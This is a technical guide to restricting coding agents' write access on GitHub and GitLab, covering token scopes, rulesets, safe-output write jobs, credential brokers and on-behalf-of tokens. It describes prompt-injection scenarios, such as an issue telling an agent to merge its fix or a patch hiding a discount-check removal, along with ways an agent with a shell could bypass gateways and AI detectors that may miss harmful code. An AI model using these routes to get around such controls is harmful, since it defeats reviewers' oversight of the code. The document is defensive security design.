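A required review protects main only if the agent's credential can't bypass it, so a team also has to decide how much the credential can do. The team can limit access by repository, operation, branch, file path and lifetime. GitHub's tokens provide fairly good control over repositories, operations and lifetime. They can't be restricted to particular branches and provide little control over file paths, so the team has to set those limits another way.

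### What a token can limit

Software that requests an installation token can limit it to a list of up to 500 repositories, according to GitHub. Without a list, the token reaches every repository in the app's installation. An app installed on 40 repositories can therefore give each task a token for only one. But anyone who steals the app's private key can issue tokens for all 40, so installing the app on a single repository is a stricter limit.

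Repository administrators can also add their repositories to an existing app installation, which expands what the agent's credential can reach. In October, GitHub (2026) extended this to apps that an organisation owner has already approved for organisation-level access. An organisation that wants to keep an agent in one repository can let only its owners add repositories.

Tokens can also limit which operations an agent can perform. When GitHub (2022) introduced fine-grained personal access tokens, it divided access into more than 50 permissions, each of which can be set to no access, read, or read and write. A token can read issues, for example, without reading any code. GitHub Apps work similarly and start with no permissions. GitHub explains that an installation token's access depends only on the app's permissions, so an administrator who installs an agent's app doesn't pass on admin rights.

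Anthropic's GitLab connector limits operations differently. A team gives Claude its own service account, whose token works for GitLab's API but not for pushing with Git. The API can also create commits, though, so the account's role in each project still matters.

Neither GitHub nor GitLab tokens can limit an agent to one branch. On GitHub, write access to "contents" covers every branch and tag. The request for an installation token has no field for a branch, and the new token format that GitHub (2026) finished introducing in October didn't change this. According to GitLab's *Fine-grained permissions for Git and other operations*, a token's push permission applies throughout a project, or in every project of a group if the token's creator chose the group.

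A ruleset can supply the missing branch limit, because GitHub checks rulesets on every push. An intermediary program can also supply it by holding the write credential and pushing the agent's work only to an allowed branch. A team can also give the agent write access only to a fork and have it propose changes from there, as adk-bot normally did. The limit then applies to a whole repository instead of a branch, so a token can enforce it.

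Apart from the separate "workflows" permission, token permissions don't distinguish between files, so an agent that can correct a typo in the documentation can also rewrite the payment code. A push ruleset can block up to 200 paths or patterns. *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) gives an example that blocks everyone except repository administrators from changing workflow files. This rule applies to people as well as agents, so a developer who wants to change a workflow has to ask an administrator.

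An installation token lasts an hour, so an agent with a longer task needs several. The program that issues them should keep the app's private key where the agent can't read it, stop issuing tokens when the task ends and revoke the last one. Teams should also check that their log filters recognise GitHub's new tokens, which are about 520 characters long instead of 40, because a filter that recognises only the old format could leave a working token in a log.

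### A configuration for one agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to fix bugs in its online shop's repository. The agent should be able to propose changes to the shop's code but never put one on main by itself.

The team first registers a GitHub App for this agent alone and installs it only on the shop's repository. The agent then has none of the exemptions that a release bot or a developer may have been given, and the team can suspend it without breaking a release. Someone who steals the agent's token can't reach the company's other private repositories. At this stage, though, they could still use it to write to any branch or tag in the shop's repository that has no rules.

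The agent needs permission to write contents and read issues. If it will open pull requests, it also needs write access to them, but with that access it could also approve a developer's change. If the person who requested each fix opens the pull request, the agent doesn't need that access, and the requester can't approve the change. The program that starts each task gives the agent a one-hour token with only these permissions.

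The team leaves out the "administration" permission, so the agent can't edit the branch rules. Apps used to need this permission just to create a repository, but since October GitHub has offered a narrower one for that. A coding agent also shouldn't have the new permission to connect a repository to other apps in the organisation. GitHub (2026) now lets apps installed on an enterprise manage enterprise-level rulesets. The agent shouldn't have that permission either, because it could then weaken rules that the repository's administrators can't change.

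Leaving out the workflows permission stops the agent, or a thief with its token, from adding a new workflow as Gheist did. But existing workflows may still run on the agent's branches, and they often run scripts that the agent can edit. If the job that tests every branch can also read the password for publishing packages, a modified test could copy it. The team should keep secrets out of jobs that run unreviewed code and give those jobs a read-only token.

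The team then adds three rulesets, which GitHub enforces together:

| Ruleset | Where it applies | What it requires | Exempt accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | main | A pull request with one approval, code owner review, and fresh approval after new commits | None |
| Commit email | All branches | A company email address on every commit | The agent's app |
| Branch names | All branches except `agent/**/*` | Only exempt accounts may create or update a branch | The developers' team |

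The review ruleset stops a direct push to main, whether it comes from the agent's own decision, an injected instruction or someone who stole the credential. It can't stop a reviewer from approving a bad change. The team should also leave Copilot's approvals turned off. GitHub offers this setting for an enterprise, an organisation or a single repository.

In this example, the commit email rule has its own ruleset because the agent's app can't use a company address. Keeping the rule separate lets the team exempt the agent from it without also exempting the agent from review. The exemption covers only the agent's own pushes. GitHub may apply the rule to a developer who merges the agent's commits, so the team should also test a merge. An agent that can follow every rule doesn't need this exemption, so the team should remove it if the agent later gains the missing ability, as Copilot did when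 GitHub enabled it to sign commits.

The branch-name ruleset confines the agent to branches that begin with `agent/`, so it can't add commits to a colleague's branch or create a branch called `release/2.0` that the deployment system might pick up. GitHub treats a merge as a push, so the ruleset should also stop the agent from merging pull requests into main, even approved ones. If an administrator disables the review ruleset to release an urgent fix, the branch-name ruleset still prevents the agent from pushing to main.

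The exemption should go to a named team of developers rather than to the write role, because the agent might count as having that role. Other automation that creates branches, such as Dependabot, also needs an exemption. Excluding branch names that begin with `dependabot/` from the rule would be easier, but the coding agent could then create branches with those names too. Other accounts with write permission can still push to the agent's branches unless a rule covers those branches as well.

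Code owner review protects the files that control automation. The agent can't change workflow files, but a developer might copy its suggestion into one, and the agent can edit the scripts that workflows run. The team makes a few experienced people the owners of the workflow files, the scripts and the agents' instruction files. GitHub recommends the same protection for Copilot's configuration. The `CODEOWNERS` file needs an owner too, or a pull request could remove the workflow folder from it without a code owner's review.

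GitHub's "required reviewers" setting avoids that last problem because its list of reviewers is part of the ruleset. According to GitHub, an administrator can name up to 15 teams, each with its own file patterns and number of approvals. Both methods require the owners' approval only for a merge, so a job may already have run a changed script on the agent's branch.

### Copilot's single branch

GitHub sets a stricter limit for Copilot cloud agent, which can push to only one branch per task. The shop's agent can change every branch under `agent/`, including those from earlier tasks.

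Copilot can't run `git push`, so GitHub's software probably makes the push and checks the branch. This would explain how GitHub can enforce a limit that can't be set with token permissions. GitHub says branch rules still apply. The agent opens pull requests as drafts and can't mark them as ready for review.

The limit also depends on where people ask Copilot to work. On an existing pull request, Copilot can push only to that pull request's source branch. This is usually one developer's working branch, but some teams open pull requests from a shared branch such as `develop` into `main`. Copilot could then push to `develop` unless a rule on that branch prevents it.

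Copilot can propose changes to workflow files, and GitHub tells reviewers to watch for these changes. By default, workflows don't run on Copilot's changes until someone with write access approves the run. GitHub also stores secrets for agents separately from secrets for Actions, so Copilot's own session can't read a deployment password the team stored only for Actions.

### Cursor's project tokens on GitLab

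Cursor's cloud agents, which run in virtual machines instead of on the developer's computer, use a separate access token for each project on gitlab.com. The token belongs to a bot user that exists only in that project. If someone steals it, they can't use it to reach the company's other private projects.

The same limit can break the project's tests. In *Gitlab with repositoryDependencies*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user describes a pipeline that imported a template from a second project. GitLab checks whether the account that started the pipeline belongs to the second project, but it doesn't let one project's bot join another project, so the pipeline failed every time the agent pushed.

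In reply, Cursor suggested rerunning the pipeline from the user's own account or fetching the shared configuration with a separate group token. The user answered that the pipeline also needed container images and software packages from other projects. In *Gitlab integration requires unreasonable access for teams*, another user says every merge request needs a manual pipeline run, so a cloud agent can't retry or fix failed pipelines.

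Users have found the setup awkward too. Cursor said that someone with the Maintainer role had to create the token, although one user later created one as a Developer. *Cursor should completely change the process for connecting to GitLab* reports that connecting one project required letting users create tokens across its whole group. Project tokens for group projects also require a paid GitLab subscription, according to Cursor's reply in *Can't start an agent in a team owned repository*. Because each connection can add another bot user, teams worry about accumulating accounts they can't easily remove.

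Several users want Cursor to accept a GitLab service account that they configure themselves. This would be a good compromise if the account could write only to the projects the agent works on and read only the projects that those projects' pipelines import from. Write access to the whole group would also fix the pipelines, but a single stolen token would then expose every project in the group.

A project token doesn't restrict the agent to a branch, so the team still has to keep it from pushing to main, for example by setting GitLab's "Allowed to push and merge" list to "No one".

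### Release bots without a general exemption

Under the shop's rules, a release job can't push a new version number to main. It is often best to keep the number in a tag instead, as semantic-release recommends.

Tags then need protection, because write access to contents covers them. If a new version tag starts the publishing job, an agent could tag a commit on its own branch and release unreviewed code. *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* (Kaschimer, 2026) gives a ruleset that lets only exempt accounts create tags beginning with `v`. Even administrators can't create these tags unless they are exempt.

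Kaschimer's ruleset also blocks deletion and force pushes. A team could add "restrict updates" to prevent someone from moving an existing tag forward to a later commit. Kaschimer suggests exempting the app or Actions bot that creates the tags, but workflows share the Actions identity, so a dedicated release app is safer. The publishing job should also check that the tagged commit is on main.

If the version number has to be on main, the bot can commit the change to a separate branch and open a pull request. Someone then has to approve each release, which many teams want anyway. This works well for a weekly release but badly for a job that raises the version number after every merge, because each change would then need a second approval.

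For frequent releases, a team can exempt a separate GitHub App from the review and branch-name rulesets and use it in a fixed job that runs a short script and contains no agent. GitHub can't limit that exemption to the file containing the version number, so the app could change anything on main. The team therefore has to protect both the script and the app's private key. It can store the key in a GitHub environment, a named group of secrets that an administrator can restrict to jobs running from main, so that a workflow on another branch can't read it.

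An agent can still draft the release notes in a separate job with read-only access. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that GitHub's Agentic Workflows divide the work similarly, with separately scoped jobs for write operations.

### The cost of narrow access

Separate identities take work to manage. A company with five agents in 40 repositories would need 200 apps to give each agent a separate app in each repository. Registering five apps and requesting tokens that each cover one repository would be more practical. Each app's key would then be more valuable to a thief, so the company would have to guard it more carefully.

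People also get around limits that interrupt their work. In *Pull request create failed*, a Cursor forum thread about missing GitHub permissions, one user recommends adding a personal access token to the agent's environment. The example token has the classic prefix, so an agent that lacked one permission could gain access to dozens of other repositories.

In *Cloud Agent unable to edit PR description or add comment*, the agent's own token could only read pull requests, so the agent couldn't update an outdated description. A user tried giving it a fine-grained token, but the agent refused to use it because its instructions said that a rejected update was final. A person had to paste in the description. The agent still had access to the stronger token and could have used it if it had ignored the instruction.

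Read-only access to pull requests is a sensible default because write access also covers approvals. The user proposed letting Cursor's own pull request tool edit more descriptions. This is better than a stronger token because the tool could make that one change without giving the agent everything else that write access allows.

GitHub faced a similar complaint about Copilot. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that GitHub treats Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project, so a person has to approve its workflow runs. If Copilot finishes a change at 6 p.m. and nobody approves the run until 9 a.m., the developer waits 15 hours to learn that a test failed. To avoid such delays, GitHub gave repository administrators the option in March 2026 to let these workflows run immediately, though approval remains the default.

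GitHub warns that skipping approval may let unreviewed code from Copilot gain write access to the repository or read its Actions secrets. Copilot can change a workflow file, and the file can set the permissions of its own job token, so securing the existing workflows isn't enough.

In a private repository, an administrator who wants faster tests could use a push ruleset to block changes to workflow files, and then remove secrets and write permissions from the workflows that run on Copilot's branches. Copilot is subject to rulesets, so it could get its code tested without being able to give the tests more access. Push rulesets aren't available for public repositories, where keeping the approval step is safer. Enterprise owners should agree on a policy with their repository administrators, since those administrators can turn off the approval step.

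## Moving write access out of the agent's process

The shop's agent still holds a write token, so an attacker who steals the token or injects instructions into the agent could change any branch under `agent/`. A team can remove this risk by not giving the agent a write token. The agent can then only request a change, and a separate program that holds the write credential checks the request and carries it out or refuses it.

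The two programs have to be properly separated. GitHub's *Under the hood* explains that everything in an ordinary GitHub Actions job shares one trust domain, so an agent that can run shell commands may find credentials in settings files, logs or the memory of other processes. A check inside that job wouldn't help much, because the agent could take the credential and push directly.

GitHub built this request-and-execute design into GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open-source tool that runs coding agents in GitHub Actions. A developer describes a task in a Markdown file, whose header specifies when the workflow runs, what the agent may read and which changes it may request, which GitHub calls safe outputs. A compiler turns the file into an Actions workflow before the agent reads any bug reports, so text in a report can't add to the permitted changes.

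### One pull request, stage by stage

Suppose someone opens an issue saying that the shop charges postage twice when it splits an order into two parcels. New issues start a workflow that declares two operations: opening one pull request and commenting on the issue that started the run. According to GitHub's documentation, the request for a pull request goes through these stages:

1. The agent job starts with a token that can read code and issues but can't change them. The agent corrects the postage code in its own copy of the repository, runs the tests and commits the result there. Nothing has changed on GitHub yet.
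2. The agent calls a tool for creating pull requests and supplies a title and description. The tool checks the structure of the request and writes it to a file. It returns an identifier, which confirms only that it recorded the request.
3. The agent job ends. GitHub stores the request and the patch, which lists the changed lines, for later jobs to download.
4. A detection job, which has no write permission, gives the request, the patch and the original prompt to another AI agent. This agent looks for leaked secrets, malicious code and breaches of policy.
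5. A write job checks the request against the declared operations and limits, and cleans the text, for example by removing links to unapproved sites. It then creates a branch and opens the pull request with its own token, which can write contents and pull requests.

The pull request then needs the same review as any other change to main. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*, operations that write code check for changes to protected files by default. A team can configure the workflow to open an issue for a person to review when a patch touches one of these files.

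The agent doesn't hold the key for its language model either. A proxy outside its container adds the key to each request to the model, and a firewall limits which websites the agent can reach.

The write job also controls where each change goes. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the rules for targets (MCP is the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools). If the workflow allows comments only on the issue that started the run, the write job takes the issue number from GitHub's record of that event. The agent can choose another issue only if the configuration sets the target to `*`. Taking the number from GitHub's record avoids the compiler's mistake in Hardy's confused deputy example.

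### An operation nobody declared

Suppose the issue also contains injected text telling the agent to merge its fix immediately. The workflow doesn't declare merging, so the agent has no tool for it. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* describes a tool, available by default, that the agent can use to report that it lacks something it needs. A person can then decide whether to allow merging in future.

The agent might instead try to write through `git push` or GitHub's API, but the server refuses because the token is read-only. The agent could also try to add a merge request to the file that the write job will read. The specification requires the write job to validate operations again after the agent job ends, so a forged entry shouldn't work either.

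This second validation matters because the write job's token may also allow it to merge the pull request. Creating a branch and merging into main both require write permission for contents, so code in the write job has to allow the first and block the second. If that code has a flaw and main has no rules, an unreviewed change could reach main. The team therefore still needs the review ruleset, with no exemption for the write job.

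The design protects better against token theft. A read-only agent job wouldn't have contained the bot token that Lisichkin copied in the ADK case. A thief could still use a stolen read token to copy private code until it expires, so the firewall remains important.

### What a permitted request can still do

An agent can put a harmful change inside a pull request it is allowed to open. Along with the postage fix, the patch might remove a check that stops customers from using a discount code twice. The request would still meet the rules on format, target and number of pull requests. GitHub acknowledges that an agent can produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits.

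Only the detection job and the human reviewer are likely to identify what the code does. GitHub's *Security Architecture* explains that the detector uses the same AI engine as the workflow by default, with different instructions. The detector may therefore share the weaknesses of the agent that wrote the patch. The document doesn't report how many harmful patches the detector catches. A team can add conventional scanners to the detection job, which is worth doing because they don't follow instructions hidden in the code.

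The team should also check what happens when the detector finds something. *Security Architecture* says the workflow fails before any write. But according to the project's current front page, GitHub now applies the team's configured policy, which may send the change for review instead of blocking it.

Limits on the number of changes apply per run, so they offer less protection when outsiders can start many runs. If each new issue starts a run that may open one pull request, someone who opens 100 issues could get 100 pull requests. The default daily spending cap is 5,000 AI credits, or $50, per workflow. In GitHub's example of an agent that sorts issues, six runs used 256.9 credits, an average of about 43. At that rate the cap would allow about 117 runs a day, though runs that write code would probably use more credits.

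A careless declaration can do more damage, because the write job will carry out what the configuration allows. These operations deserve particular attention:

| Declared operation | What the agent could request | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing to a pull request's branch, with target `*` | A commit on a colleague's open pull request | Allow only the pull request that started the run |
| Submitting reviews | An approval | Allow only comments |
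| Approving workflow runs | The start of a run that was waiting for a person | Leave it undeclared |
| Starting other workflows | A run of any listed workflow, including one that publishes releases | List only workflows that can't push or deploy |
| Merging pull requests | A merge into main | Leave it undeclared |

GitHub recommends the comment-only setting for automated reviews, but if the configuration doesn't restrict reviews, the agent can request an approval. The identity that submits the approval and the repository's settings determine whether it counts towards main's approval requirement.

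GitHub describes the merge operation as experimental. By default, the operation allows one merge per run, after the configured policy checks pass. A team can also turn on automatic merging for pull requests that a workflow creates. GitHub withholds automatic merging if the detector advises caution, or if the patch changes a protected file and the team requires review for such changes. However, GitHub warns that successfully requesting a review doesn't prove that the repository requires a person's approval. If main doesn't require approval, a harmful patch that passes the detector and the tests can merge without anyone reading it.

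A team can make the write job wait for a person's approval by assigning it to a GitHub environment with required reviewers. This is usually redundant for a pull request into main, which someone has to review anyway. It is more useful for operations that main's rules don't cover, such as starting a release workflow.

### Workflows outside these protections

GitHub Agentic Workflows, an open source tool, became generally available on 28 October 2026 (Rojas, 2026). It had been in technical preview since February, and GitHub (2026) announced the public preview in June. It is now available on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans. Rojas notes that GitHub hasn't published adoption figures since the release, so it isn't clear how many teams use this design.

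The main caveat, which InfoQ noted in its November coverage of the release, is that the protections don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs, so they depend on how each team configures its workflows.

Direct write permission puts a write token back in the agent job. In its public preview documentation, GitHub described workflows as read-only unless the author explicitly grants more. If someone grants write permission for contents, the agent may be able to push directly, and the limits on safe outputs won't apply to that push. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends strict mode, which blocks write permissions, for production workflows. *Under the hood* describes strict mode as the default, so a team would probably have to turn it off before granting write access, and a developer might do that when a workflow fails with a permission error.

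A workflow can request one write permission, `id-token: write`, without a safe output. The workflow can use this permission to sign in to a cloud provider, but not to change the repository. But if the cloud account lets the workflow deploy software, and the agent can use that sign-in, the agent could change the live shop without touching main.

Custom jobs run steps that the team writes, with whatever permissions the team gives them. Suppose the team adds a job that takes a version number from the agent and pushes it to main with the exempt release app's key. GitHub's built-in handlers don't check this push. The job's author has to make sure that the agent's text is a valid version number, that the job never runs it as a command and that the commit changes nothing else. A mistake could let the agent use the release app's exemption without holding its key.

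A stronger token in the write job is also risky. GitHub's *Triggering CI* suggests adding a fine-grained personal access token with write permission for contents so that tests start automatically on the agent's pull requests. If an administrator creates that token, the write job also gains the administrator's exemptions on main. If a person approves the test runs instead, the token doesn't need to be stored.

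The ADK case shows another problem with custom tokens. If the write job had posted comments with adk-bot's token, the first agent couldn't have stolen the token, but it could still have requested the comment that started the second agent.

The compiled workflow lists every job's permissions, so an auditor can check that the agent job has no write permissions, then look for custom jobs and stored tokens. The team should require code owner review for both the Markdown file and the compiled file. GitHub's specification includes a check for settings changed after compilation, but a developer who edits the Markdown and recompiles it would probably produce matching files.

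### Credential brokers and tool gateways

GitHub holds the agent's requests until the agent finishes. This makes them easier to inspect, but it means the agent can't open a pull request, see a test fail on GitHub and correct the code in the same run. The write job can delay a request until the one it depends on succeeds, but it doesn't undo completed operations if a later one fails.

A credential broker holds the token and uses it on the agent's behalf while the agent is still working, so the agent gets the result of each operation straight away. Zhou and Zhang describe two research systems of this kind. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan, then passes requests through a proxy that keeps reusable credentials away from the agent. SUDP ties a user's approval to a standard description of an operation. A custodian holds the credentials and carries out the operation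 only if it matches the approval.

At the shop, a system like SUDP could ask Alice to approve pushing one particular commit to `agent/postage-fix`. If the agent then asked to push that commit to main, the custodian would refuse because the request wouldn't match her approval. This works only if the description Alice approves includes every detail that matters. If she approved "push the postage fix", with no branch or commit specified, the agent could choose both.

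A tool gateway checks each tool call and its arguments against a set of rules. Progent, for example, requires approval before anyone expands its rules. ToolFence checks where sensitive values came from and whether the calls stay within a budget. A team could use such rules to allow pushes only to branches under `agent/` and reject a branch name that the agent took from a bug report.

The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. If the agent also has a shell and a write token, it can run Git directly and bypass the gateway. A team that uses a gateway should therefore keep the token behind it, as a broker would.

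Other systems enforce limits closer to the network or operating system. AgentBound confines the processes that provide tools to an agent, and ceLLMate intercepts a browser's web requests. Zhou and Zhang point out that these systems can cover routes that tool-call checks may miss, but their precision depends on how well a policy translates into the requests they intercept. A rule against changing main is easy to apply to a tool with a branch-name field but harder to apply to web traffic, where a push, a merge and an edit in the browser all look different.

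The survey compares these mechanisms by what they control and what they depend on. This comparison helps a team find where each one could fail, but it doesn't show how often they stop real attacks. For a team already on GitHub, safe outputs are probably easier to start with, unless the agent has to react to the results of its own writes.

### The intermediary's own permissions

Whichever design a team chooses, the program with the credential has to read text that the agent wrote, so an attacker who controls the agent controls part of that program's input. Elad Meged's attacks on Anthropic's pipeline relied on flaws in the software around the model. If the program with the credential has similar flaws, the attacker may be able to use any of its permissions.

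GitHub reduces this risk by limiting what the write job accepts from the agent. For example, an agent can attach a text file to an issue by giving its path. A component without write access opens the file and passes only its contents to the write job. If the write job opened the file itself, the agent might be able to give it the path of a file that contains a credential on the machine where that job runs.

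GitHub's specification also requires each write job to have only the permissions it needs. A job that creates issues, for example, should be able to write issues but not pull requests. However, *Safe Outputs* refers to a consolidated write job, so a workflow that declares several operations may give one job the permissions for all of them. A team can separate these permissions by using one workflow to comment on issues and another to propose code.

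A broker that serves many agents needs even more care because it may be able to reach every repository they work on. It should limit its token for each task as narrowly as the shop's agent did, and its account should stay off main's bypass list. If the account is on that list, a single mistake in the broker's rules could let any of those agents change main without review.

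## On-behalf-of identity: credentials that name the person and the agent

A broker that pushes code for many people's agents must check the permissions of the person behind each request as well as its own. Otherwise, a colleague who can read a repository but not change it could get a change pushed by asking an agent. An on-behalf-of identity, a credential that names both the person who delegated a task and the agent that performs it, can prevent this.

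### Three ways to give an agent access

The simplest arrangement is impersonation, in which the agent uses Alice's credential. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) explains that a server receiving such a credential cannot distinguish the agent from Alice. OAuth is a standard that lets an app use someone's account on another service without knowing the password. The credential may cover only some of Alice's rights or expire quickly, but within those limits the agent can do whatever she can.

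A team can instead give the agent a service account. GitLab's *Service accounts* describes ordinary service accounts, which authenticate with a personal access token and can push code. The server can then identify which account made a push but not who asked for it. Anyone who can give the agent a task can use its permissions.

With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity and the credential also names Alice. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South et al., 2025) argues that delegation should replace impersonation. The paper was written for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards for online services.

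The table shows what happens when three people each ask an agent to push to a branch that only Maintainers may change. On GitLab, a Reporter can read the code, a Developer can also push to unprotected branches, and a Maintainer can manage the project.

| Who asks for the push | Agent uses the person's credential | Agent uses its own Maintainer account | Credential names both, and the agent's account is a Developer |
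|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| Developer | Refused | Accepted | Refused |
| Maintainer | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

An agent that uses a Maintainer's credential has the Maintainer's permissions, so a mistake or an injected instruction can change the protected branch. Giving the agent its own Maintainer account is worse in one respect, because a Reporter can then use the agent to make changes that their own role forbids. The server refuses all three requests (the mistaken one, the injected one and the Reporter's) only when it checks the permissions of both the person and the agent, and the agent is a Developer. The Maintainer can still read the agent's work and push it personally.

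Many organisations seem to use the riskier arrangements. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of about 80 sources, cites data showing that 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as independent identities. The others run agents on shared API keys (45.6 percent) or on credentials inherited from people. Even organisations that give agents their own identities may not record who assigned each task.

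### The intersection rule

When the server checks both parties, it should allow an action only if the person, the agent and the token all permit it:

allowed actions = person's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ token scope

The symbol ∩ means intersection, which is whatever the sets have in common. If Alice is a Maintainer, she can read code and push to working branches and main. If the agent's account is a Developer, it can read code and push to working branches, but it can't push to main. If the task is only to explain a bug, the team can issue a token with a read scope so that the agent can't push anywhere.

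The server has to apply the rule to each resource separately, because Alice may be a Maintainer in one project and have no access to another.

Naming both the person and the agent in a credential limits nothing unless the server allows only what both are permitted to do. If the server applies only the person's permissions and just records the agent's name, a Maintainer's agent could still push to main. If it applies only the agent's permissions and just records the person's name, a Reporter could use the agent to exceed their role. A team can test for both faults by having someone with little access ask a powerful agent for a harmless change, and someone with broad access ask a restricted agent for one. The server should refuse both.

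If a team responds to a refused push by making the agent's account a Maintainer, the agent can push to the branch whenever it works for a Maintainer, even if that person didn't want the push. The server would still refuse requests from Reporters and Developers, so this is safer than a Maintainer account that can push no matter who is asking. On GitLab, setting the branch's push list to "No one" stops both the agent and the Maintainer from pushing to it.

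The intersection rule also solves only part of the confused deputy problem. A Reporter can no longer use the agent's authority to make a change. But if Alice asks the agent to fix a bug and a stranger has hidden instructions in the bug report, the credential names only Alice and the agent, so the stranger's permissions are never checked. The stranger can then direct the agent to do anything that the permissions of Alice, the agent and the token all allow.

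### How token exchange works

The specification by Jones and colleagues is also known as RFC 8693. It is a proposed standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. It describes how a program can trade one token for another, and an on-behalf-of exchange for Alice could go like this:

1. Alice signs in, and the program that runs the agent receives a token representing her.
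2. The program sends this token to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. It also sends a token representing the agent.
3. The authorisation server validates both tokens and decides whether its policy lets this agent act for Alice.
4. It issues a new token, which the agent presents to the hosting platform.

The decoded contents of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.shop.example",
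  "aud": "https://code.shop.example",
  "sub": "alice",
  "scope": "read_code push_code",
  "exp": 1796428800,
  "act": {
    "sub": "bug-fix-agent"
  }
}
```

The outer `sub`, short for subject, identifies the person whose authority the agent is using. The `act` entry, short for actor, identifies the agent. The other entries give the token's issuer, its scope, its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, and the service that should accept it.

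If the program sends only Alice's token, the exchange can produce impersonation but not delegation. Sending the program's own token as well doesn't guarantee delegation, because the authorisation server controls whether the new token names both parties. A team that buys an agent product with "on-behalf-of" access should therefore check that a decoded token names both the person and the agent before relying on the description.

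Alice's original token can contain a `may_act` entry that names who may act for her. The authorisation server can then refuse an exchange requested by another agent that has obtained the token. Jones and colleagues also warn against letting programs exchange tokens without authenticating themselves, since anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for other tokens.

The specification covers the exchange and the format of the names but leaves most of the permissions policy to whoever runs the servers. A hosting platform could accept the standard-format example token, read `alice` and never look up what `bug-fix-agent` may do, so it would not enforce the intersection of their permissions.

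### Drafts written for agents

Token exchange starts with a token that already represents Alice, but it doesn't specify how the program gets that token or how Alice agrees to let a particular agent act for her. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes adding both steps to the ordinary OAuth sign-in, in which an app sends the user's browser to the authorisation server for approval.

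Under the draft, the app adds a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent. Once Alice approves, the server returns a short-lived code tied to her, the app and that agent. To exchange the code for an access token, the app also sends an `actor_token` that proves the agent's identity. The server issues the access token only if the agent in the `actor_token` is the one in `requested_actor`, so if Alice approves the bug-fixing agent, a different agent can't use her approval.

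This check is an improvement, but the draft makes the consent screen optional for the authorisation server, even though Senarath and Dissanayaka present explicit consent as a main feature in the introduction. A server that skipped the screen could issue a token naming Alice for work she had never heard of.

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the IETF, and each version expires after six months unless a new one replaces it. Senarath and Dissanayaka posted the third and latest version of their draft on 25 August 2025. South cited the proposal that October as an example of proper delegation, and the draft expired on 26 February 2026.

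*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft, proposes a common format for naming the actor in different kinds of token. Many services now infer the agent's identity from the app's registration, which doesn't work if one registered app runs several agents, such as a bug fixer, a documentation writer and a release agent. The draft keeps the `act` entry and adds a field for the type of actor, such as an AI agent or a service. It advises servers to consider the person and the current actor as a pair, but leaves each organisation to decide whether that agent may act for that person. A shared format would make it easier for different products to limit the agent to permissions that both it and the person hold, but the format would not enforce that limit itself.

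*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) goes further by putting detailed conditions in the token. In its example, a shopping agent may add an item to a basket if the item costs no more than 50. A hosting platform could in principle use the same method to restrict pushes to branches under `agent/`, a limit that GitHub's and GitLab's tokens can't express. The platform would have to run software to evaluate the conditions on every push.

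A broader proposal, *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), has made the most progress. It explains how to apply existing standards to agents without inventing new protocols. People from Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and the identity company Okta helped write it. The IETF's working group on the identity of running software has adopted the draft for further development but hasn't approved it as a standard.

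| Proposal | Latest version | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sign-in, by Senarath and Dissanayaka | August 2025 | Expired on 26 February 2026 |
| Actor format, by McGuinness | April 2026 | Past its stated expiry date of 1 November 2026 |
| Conditions in tokens, by Liu and colleagues | July 2026 | Individual draft, valid until 7 January 2027 |
| Guidance for agents, by Kasselman and colleagues | July 2026 | Replaced in September 2026 by a working group draft |

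A team building its own broker can reasonably use `sub` and `act` now, because they come from the 2020 specification and the newer proposals keep them. The team will have to write the permission checks itself.

### How GitLab checks both parties

GitLab's composite identity is an on-behalf-of design for its agent platform, which runs "flows", tasks that an agent carries out in several steps. *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform*, a GitLab design record, describes how a flow gets its account. When a group owner adds the flow to a group, GitLab creates a service account for it in that group. When a Maintainer then adds the flow to a project, GitLab gives the account the Developer role there.

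Each time someone starts the flow, GitLab issues a one-time token. The service account owns the token, and the token's scopes include the person's user ID in the form `user:$ID`. If Alice's ID is 123, the scope is `user:123`. When the agent makes a request, GitLab reads that scope, looks up both accounts and returns an error unless both have access.

GitLab explains that when a Maintainer starts a flow, the more restrictive Developer role applies (the last column of the earlier table). This should keep the agent off a branch reserved for Maintainers. The same principle protects confidential information. When it introduced the design, GitLab (2025) gave the example of a confidential issue that the agent can't read, even when working for a person who can. A person also doesn't gain access to a private project through the agent's membership in it.

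GitLab also said at the time that a composite identity with no link to a person would have no access to anything. This helps protect against theft, because a thief can't use the agent's account without a token that also names a person. A stolen token that names both still works, but only within the permissions that the person and the agent share.

The token's other scopes are the third part of the intersection rule. The token that runs a flow is limited to two scopes for GitLab's AI features, but the flow's automated job also has a job token with different permissions. To find out whether an agent can write to main, a team should therefore test both a push from inside a flow and a request to GitLab's API.

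GitLab sets this up for its own agents, but a company that connects another agent has to turn on enforcement for the service account and allow the `user:` scope in the OAuth app. Neither setting appears on GitLab's settings pages. GitLab suggests testing the finished token by requesting a project, which should succeed only if both the person and the service account can read it. This test is worth running once with a project that only the person can read and once with a project that only the service account can read. Composite identity also requires a paid GitLab tier.

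### Where composite identity stops

In its newest documentation, GitLab applies composite identity to agents and flows that execute on runners, the machines that carry out its automated jobs, but not to its agentic chat on the website or in code editors. GitLab doesn't explain there which permissions the chat uses instead. The chat probably uses the developer's own access. If so, a Maintainer who asks for a fix in the editor gives the agent more access than a flow would have.

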